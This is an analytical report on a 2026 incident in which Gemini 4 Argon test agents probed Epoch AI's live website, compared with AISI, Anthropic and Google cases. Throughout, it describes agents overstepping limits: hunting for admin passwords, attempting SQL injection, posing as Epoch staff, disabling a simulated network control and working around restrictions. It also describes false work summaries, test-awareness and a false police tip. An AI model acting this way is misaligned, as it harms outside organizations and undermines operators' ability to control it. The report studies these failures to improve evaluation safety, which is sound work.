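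That suspicion would only partly excuse the agents, because a wrong guess would harm Epoch. Suspecting a test also doesn't reliably make a model behave better. The reader of the earlier Gemini study notes that awareness of being tested sometimes made the models act more safely and sometimes less, and describes the reasoning behind the less safe behavior as "this is a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". An Argon agent that reasoned this way might impersonate an employee because it thought the evaluator wanted a demonstration. The same agent might be honest in a real office if it could tell that the office was real.

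AISI was similarly unsure how far the model in its July incident recognized that it was acting against real people. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes the institute's technical paper on this point.

Trajectory Labs could test how such beliefs affect Argon in a closed environment by telling half the agents that the site belongs to a real organization with no part in the test. Mistaken belief would be a good explanation if those agents behaved much better than the rest, and a poor one if they behaved the same.

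Reading the agents' reasoning would help, but it might not settle the matter. *why do models task game*, a study mainly of the model DeepSeek v4 Pro, examines cases in which models misrepresent their own work. The reasoning in these cases often contains no plan to deceive. Typically, the model just writes that it will now summarize what it has done, then gives a false summary. An Argon transcript without the words "I will pretend to be an employee" would therefore be weak evidence of innocence. A transcript in which an agent called the site real and then carried on would be much more informative.

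### The final test, without internet access

In the last round, Trajectory Labs put the agents in an environment with no internet access, and some still tried to switch off a simulated control that restricted their network connection.

The test shows that the agents' attempts to get around limits did not depend on Epoch's live website, the hotline or anything else particular to the first round. In that round the agents tried to get past Epoch's protections, while in the test they targeted a control on their own network access, which belongs to whoever runs them. An agent that removes such a control interferes with its operator's ability to limit it, and safety researchers worry about that more than about an agent probing a website.

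It is less clear whether the agents saw it that way. As with the blocks on Epoch's site, it matters whether they knew their operator had cut the connection on purpose or thought it was a technical fault. 凤凰网 doesn't report what the agents saw, how many tried, whether any succeeded or whether the order never to give up still applied.

The setup may also have encouraged the misconduct. An evaluator who places a switch within an agent's reach, and sets a task that appears to need what the switch gives access to, makes one kind of misconduct easy. This is a legitimate way to find out whether a model will ever do it, but a poor way to estimate how often the model would look for such a switch unprompted. What the agents believed is also even less certain here than in the first event, because an artificial control in a sealed environment is easier to recognize as a test than a real institute's website.

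### The comparisons a firm conclusion would need

Trajectory Labs varied where the agents worked, moving them from the live site to a copy and then to a sealed environment. Trajectory Labs would have to vary the prompt, the task and the model to tell how much of the agents' behavior came from the model and how much came from the prompt.

| Comparison | Result that would implicate the prompt or task | Result that would implicate the model |
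|---|---|---|
| Same task, without the order never to stop | Agents report failure and stop | Agents still look for passwords and pose as staff |
| Same order, with the answers on a public page | Agents find the answers by permitted means | Agents try to break in before searching the public pages |
| Other models, with the same task and order | Most behave as Argon did | Most stay within their permissions |

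If the other models all behaved like Argon, the cause could be the prompt, or a fault that current models share because their developers train them in similar ways. Also running the other models without the order would help to separate these explanations.

To draw a firm conclusion, readers would also need to know what share of Argon agents stopped or admitted failure. That share is probably the most useful figure for anyone deciding whether to use the model, because a model that lies in one of 80 runs needs supervision, while one that lies in 40 of them is unfit for the job.

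The press accounts of Trajectory Labs' work include none of these comparisons and no count of the agents that stopped. They give the numbers of agents, requests (36,411) and messages (487), but nobody can calculate a rate of misconduct from these totals, because an agent that sent a thousand harmless requests adds more to them than one that tried a single injection and quit.

Better figures are available for AISI's July incident. Scientific American reports that the institute examined 122 runs involving seven models and found 19 actions outside the test's intended scope, in 10 of the runs (about 8%). Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, so nine of the ten runs were Mythos 5's and the other five models had none. These numbers make it reasonable to suspect something about Mythos 5 in particular, although calculating a proper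 rate would also require the number of runs per model.

An experiment with 80 agents could be large enough. Suppose Trajectory Labs ran 40 with the order never to stop and 40 without it, each on its own. If 20 misbehaved with the order and 4 without it, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, but it could easily explain counts of 20 and 16. Even if none of the 40 agents in a group misbehaved, the true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 7% at the usual 95% confidence level.

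This calculation depends on each agent acting on its own. The agents exchanged tips on something like a message board they had built themselves, 凤凰网 reports, and the agent that obtained credentials had used another agent's tip. If one agent had an idea and 39 others read about it, that is closer to one case than to 40 as evidence of how often Argon comes up with such ideas, though it is still evidence that the others were willing to act on the idea. It is unclear from the accounts whether the agents were already sharing tips during the first event.

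The test could also easily record how many agents made up an answer. *why do models task game* reports a statistically significant correlation across many models between cheating on agent tasks and inventing plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a software tool that does not exist. The paper treats this as weak evidence of a general tendency, since both behaviors could have a common cause, such as the developer's priorities. Trajectory Labs' invented problems make it possible to measure both in the same runs. If the agents that looked for passwords were also the ones that fabricated answers, a general disregard for honesty would be a more plausible explanation than a misunderstanding about website permissions.

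### Google's own assessment of the model

The alignment assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a part on "specification gaming, cheating and overreach". Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task in an unintended way. Overreach, in ordinary usage, means doing more than one has permission to do, which fairly describes an agent that is allowed to read a website and tries to log in as its administrator. This part of the assessment is therefore the closest counterpart to Trajectory Labs' test.

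Epoch's account and Google's report would be compatible even if Google measured a low rate of overreach, because the average over many ordinary tasks can be low while the rate on an impossible task with an insistent prompt is high. A useful comparison would use tasks of similar length and difficulty, with similar pressure to finish. Google's report also dates from the month of the model's release, and Google most likely wrote it before the events Epoch describes.

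Google assessed Argon's cyber ability separately, against what it calls critical capability levels, which are thresholds at which a model could contribute to severe harm without adequate protections. The assessment includes elicitation (efforts to bring out a model's best performance) and tests by independent outsiders. Moon (2026) reports in *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* that Google trained the model to be highly capable in cybersecurity defense. Much of that knowledge is also useful for attack, since a defender has to know what an SQL injection looks like.

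The Epoch events show little about how good a hacker Argon is. SQL injection is an old technique that beginners learn, and the attempts on epoch.ai apparently failed. The agents were trying to finish a task, and nobody was measuring how well they could hack at their best. A strong result in Google's cyber assessment would still make the events more worrying, because a model that exceeds its permissions does more damage if it is good at hacking.

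Neither Punto Informatico nor 凤凰网 quotes a reply from Google about the agents' conduct. Google did defend an earlier Gemini model after it got into three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test in May. *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports Google's explanation that the model mistook the websites for part of its test. Google called this "mistaken identity" and did not consider it misalignment, according to *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said that the model had stopped in all three cases and had "acted appropriately".

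That defense depends on the model having mistaken its target and stopped once it saw the mistake. It would be hard to extend to Argon as a whole, because the agents that recognized Epoch's copy went to find the real site instead of stopping. Google could answer that they had permission to read that site, which is a reasonable defense of opening its public pages but doesn't cover the search for administrator passwords or the messages in the names of Epoch's employees. To defend those actions, Google would have to argue that the agents thought the whole exercise was staged, and it would need their recorded reasoning to be convincing.

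## How the test reached a real website, and how other cases compare

The agents could reach epoch.ai only because Trajectory Labs had connected them to the internet, and it had also directed them at a real institute's benchmark. The test's design is therefore partly responsible for what happened, however much responsibility Gemini 4 Argon also bears.

### What Trajectory Labs says it did wrong

Trajectory Labs has admitted two faults in its procedure, according to 凤凰网. It ran the experiment without the consent of the organization its agents attacked, and it relied too heavily on the model's built-in safeguards without adding any of its own.

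Relying on the safeguards was the odder mistake. Trajectory Labs was testing whether Argon would break through limits to finish a job, but it counted on those same limits to keep the job from hurting anyone, so Epoch was safe only if Argon stayed within them.

The reasoning behind this was probably that Argon was already on sale, customers could send it onto the internet whenever they liked, and the task concerned mathematics. A team that plans a hacking test expects hacking and prepares for it. Trajectory Labs was also looking for misconduct, so it needed to prepare for finding some.

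Trajectory Labs also had plenty of warning. By late October, AISI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had all been in the news over test agents that acted against real systems. On October 23, around the time of the test, AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), which says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The best-known cases came from cybersecurity tests, some with safeguards switched off, which may be why Trajectory Labs saw no parallel with its own test.

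The company now recommends that anyone testing for misalignment use a fully isolated sandbox, even if, as in its own experiment, the model is already public and the test has nothing to do with cybersecurity. It has also begun drafting safety standards for such tests, and points out that the industry has no common ones.

The lack of a common standard is a weak excuse for not getting Epoch's consent. Security firms normally get written permission before testing a client's defenses, with a list of the systems they may touch and someone to call if things go wrong. Trajectory Labs could have emailed Epoch to arrange the same.

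Neely (2026), a technology consultant, writes in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* that Trajectory Labs also disclosed a gap in oversight that arose when a manager went on medical leave. Neely does not specify when the leave began, so the gap may explain the first event, the later returns to the live site, or only part of either. A test that depends on one person's attention needs a deputy or an automatic stop, especially if the agents are told never to stop on their own.

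### What Epoch asks of evaluators

Neely writes that, in its report, Epoch proposed three minimum standards for companies that test AI: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards.

It matters that consent is informed. If Trajectory Labs had asked only whether its agents could read Epoch's public pages, Epoch might have agreed readily, since anyone may read them, without knowing that dozens of agents with an impossible task were coming. A useful request would have described the task, the instruction to persist and the kinds of misconduct Trajectory Labs was looking for.

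Asking Epoch for permission would not have spoiled the experiment, because the agents didn't need to know that Epoch had agreed. Epoch's staff might have reacted differently to strange messages if they had expected them, but an organization can agree to a test without warning every employee. Companies do this when they send their own staff fake phishing emails.

Epoch can give consent only for itself. One agent later fetched the site's public pages through an outside service whose owner nobody had asked for permission. An agent with an open internet connection can contact almost any organization, and an evaluator can't get permission from all of them.

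Monitoring can catch some problems that consent does not prevent. If someone at Trajectory Labs had stopped the agents ten minutes after the hotline opened, the agents would have made about 2,000 requests at their average pace, instead of 36,411. A person could not read the output of 40 agents that quickly, but a simple program could pause any agent that opened a login page and then alert a person. The evaluator is in the best position to monitor the agents because it can switch them off, while Epoch could only block them or write to them.

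Full reporting is harder to define. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) makes separate recommendations for what a report should include and for what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask. Trajectory Labs could hardly publish every transcript, because some contain working methods for getting around blocks, but if it deletes them, nobody can check its account later. Epoch has the same reason to keep its server logs and the hotline's messages.

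These proposals are voluntary. An AI developer can impose rules on the evaluators it works with, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions practices the company has developed for outside evaluators. Such rules would not apply to a firm that buys access to a public model like any other customer.

### When Google found out

Google knew about the agents' conduct by November 17, when Punto Informatico reported that the company had been told. The article doesn't identify who told Google or give a date. Trajectory Labs had suspended its tests on November 2, so Google may have heard while they were still running or in the 15 days after the suspension.

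The date matters because other customers were using the same model and only Google could change it. Epoch learned the next morning whose agents were on its website, which was what it needed to know, but Google also needed to know that its model could behave this way with its API safeguards on.

Google could in principle have noticed what the agents were doing without being told, because the text they read and wrote passed through its API. Neither Punto Informatico nor 凤凰网 reports that Google raised an alarm. Its monitoring may have missed the agents or flagged them too late for anyone to act, or Google may have considered a few dozen agents looking for mathematics answers too minor to pursue.

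It is unclear whether Google has improved the protections since, and some of the conduct would be hard to fix quickly. A filter can look for SQL injection, which has a recognizable form. Writing a message in someone else's name is harder to filter because an assistant that drafts its user's emails does this routinely, and the filter would need information about who had authorized what. Google would probably have to train the model to behave differently, then check that it was still useful for honest work. The absence of an announced change by mid-November is therefore poor evidence that Google was doing nothing.

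### What a closed environment costs

A sealed sandbox would have spared Epoch all three events. The objection is that a model may behave differently in a sandbox than it does for customers, so the test could mislead the evaluator. That would be serious because, according to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), such tests inform decisions including whether a model is ready for release and which safeguards to release with it.

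A copy of a website can also be easy to recognize, because pages are missing, searches return too little, and nobody answers messages believably. Some of Trajectory Labs' agents recognized the local copy of epoch.ai.

In its October report, AISI describes testing newer Claude models on a replay of its July incident. The newer models attacked less often and remarked more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate alone doesn't show whether they are better behaved or better at spotting a test and behaving well while it lasts.

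Using a live website did not guarantee a natural reaction either, because the task itself may have looked staged. Trajectory Labs took on all the drawbacks of using a real site without being sure that the test would be realistic.

The test also needed less realism than many evaluations do, because the internet could not help any agent complete the task honestly. A sandbox with a decent copy of the site, a simulated search engine and a mailbox answered by a researcher would have let the agents hunt for passwords, attempt injections and pose as staff. In the last round, some agents misbehaved even without an internet connection.

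AISI had a stronger reason to accept the risk. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that the institute gave its agents internet access because real attackers have it. Testing a model without an attacker's usual tools may underestimate how much damage it could do.

After its incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tightened its controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs its tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around October 1, about two months after the incident. Tighter controls are a middle course between open internet access and none. For instance, an evaluator could let agents read a short list of websites but hold every outgoing message until a person approves it. This would have stopped the impersonation of Epoch's staff. It would be less reliable against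 attacks on a website, because a harmful command can be hidden in what looks like an ordinary page request.

Another way to recover realism is to study what models do outside tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses models' awareness of being tested alongside external validity (how well a test result carries over to real use). OpenAI combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and with audits that try to bring out bad behavior. An evaluator that can combine these methods doesn't need one experiment to be both dangerous and lifelike. Trajectory Labs, though, can't see how other Argon customers' agents behave. Google might be able to, which is a reason for it to take part in such research.

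Isolation can also fail without anyone noticing. Trajectory Labs wrongly thought its redirection would keep agents on the copy. Punto Informatico also recommends sandboxes, and sensibly adds that evaluators should check them for weaknesses. Even that may not be enough, because researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent such incidents as agents become more capable.

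### Three other cases from 2026

In May, isolation failed while the security firm Irregular was testing an earlier Gemini model's ability to hack, and the model reached the open internet. It then entered three companies' websites, which, according to Google, it mistook for part of the exercise. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the failed isolation to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner.

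Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Irregular was also involved in similar incidents with Meta's and OpenAI's models. If several developers hire the same firm, a single setup error like this can expose outsiders to several developers' models.

Google did not disclose the May test until The Wall Street Journal approached it in September. It said it had kept quiet because it did not regard the case as misalignment. That is a strange reason, since a company whose website an AI has entered by guessing a password has the same interest in knowing whether the AI was disobedient or confused. Sabin notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) that Google had been one of the only AI labs not to disclose a security lapse. This probably reflected its disclosure policy more than its safety record.

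In its July test, AISI allowed internet access intentionally, not through a misconfiguration, and switched off the filters that developers use to catch cyberattacks, according to an AISI statement quoted by CyberScoop. The agent searched the internet for words related to its task and found a software project that it apparently mistook for part of the exercise, according to AISI material that Willison reproduces. It then tried to get malicious code into the project. An outsider who was suspicious ran some of the code to test it, which briefly gave the agent access it should not have had. AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

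AISI tested whether mistaken identity explained the attacks by replaying the scenario and telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test. The rate of attacks did not fall. This does not refute Google's account of the May test, which concerned another model, but a developer who offers confusion as an excuse should run the same check.

On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a review of occasions, both in tests and outside them, when Claude had acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, much as the Gemini agents did when Trajectory Labs tried to keep them off epoch.ai. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal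 evaluations.

In one of these actions, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

Anthropic included internal use, which shows a limit of the advice about sandboxes. Isolation can protect outsiders while a model is being tested, but not when the same model does work that requires the internet, such as booking travel or researching suppliers.

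| Case (2026) | Who ran the test | Was internet access intended? | Did the agents think the target was in scope? | What they reached | Notification and publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October | Trajectory Labs | Yes, though not to epoch.ai after the move to a local copy | Unclear; they had permission to read the site | Epoch's live site and staff hotline; no private data, by Epoch's account | Epoch learned of the source the next morning; public on November 13 |
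| Gemini, May | Irregular, testing Google's model | No | Yes, according to Google | Three companies' websites, by guessing credentials | Public after about four months |
| AISI, July | AISI | Yes | Apparently, by mistake | A real software project and people connected with it | Internal alert about 12 hours after the run; public a week later |
| Claude, reported in October | Anthropic; some cases came from internal use | Yes, in at least some evaluations | Unclear; in most cases Claude worked around a restriction | Real websites, including US government sites | About two months for the false police tip; public on October 9 |

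The times in the last column do not all measure the same thing. mtslive's *Look at Them, Dancing* reports that AISI's evaluation ended at 11 p.m. on a Monday and that the institute had raised a security alert by 11 the next morning. That alert was internal to AISI, whereas the next-morning call in the Epoch case went to the affected organization. Both were fast, but the figure for Epoch covers only the first event, and Trajectory Labs may have taken longer to report the returns to the live site.

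The organizations also divide the blame differently. AISI accepts that its own choices enabled the conduct "to some degree" but still calls some of the model's behavior new and potentially deceptive. Anthropic, writing in August about AISI's test and three earlier incidents, blamed both a failure of operational security and its models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Google found no fault in its model's alignment after the May test. Sharing the blame, as AISI and Anthropic do, fits the Epoch case better, because Trajectory Labs gave the agents the opportunity and the agents used it to do things nobody had asked for.

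### What is unusual about the Epoch case

Epoch, whose website the agents probed, published a report on the incident, and Trajectory Labs published another, so readers can compare the two sides. Neely's essay dates both reports to November 13. In the other three cases, the public mostly heard from the organization that ran the test or developed the model, which has an interest in how the story sounds.

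Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, did this before Epoch. It published a long account of a break-in in July, before OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. It is rarer for both sides to publish reports on the same day.

Neely argues that this arrangement kept both organizations honest because, although no regulator required either report, Trajectory Labs was certain that Epoch would publish. The argument is more convincing about honesty than about the decision to publish. An evaluator that expects the other side to publish its server logs would be foolish to leave out an attack those logs contain. But AISI published within about a week without facing a rival account, and Trajectory Labs may have been equally willing. Neely also concedes that two reports are little evidence and that both organizations had reputations to protect.

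The test's conditions were also closer to ordinary use than AISI's. AISI said its agents had worked without the usual filters, in conditions that "do not reflect how frontier models are made available to the public". Trajectory Labs reportedly left Google's safeguards on and set a task unrelated to hacking. The agents did less damage than Gemini did in May, but the case may be more relevant to people who use such models at work.

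Finally, Epoch was unusually well equipped to understand what was happening, because its staff study AI and thought to give the agents a way to write to them. A small shop with the same traffic would probably have blocked it and never learned the cause. The Philadelphia police received a message and had no way of knowing for about two months that an AI had sent it. Other organizations have probably had similar visits without recognizing them, so the published cases are a poor guide to how often agents stray onto real websites.
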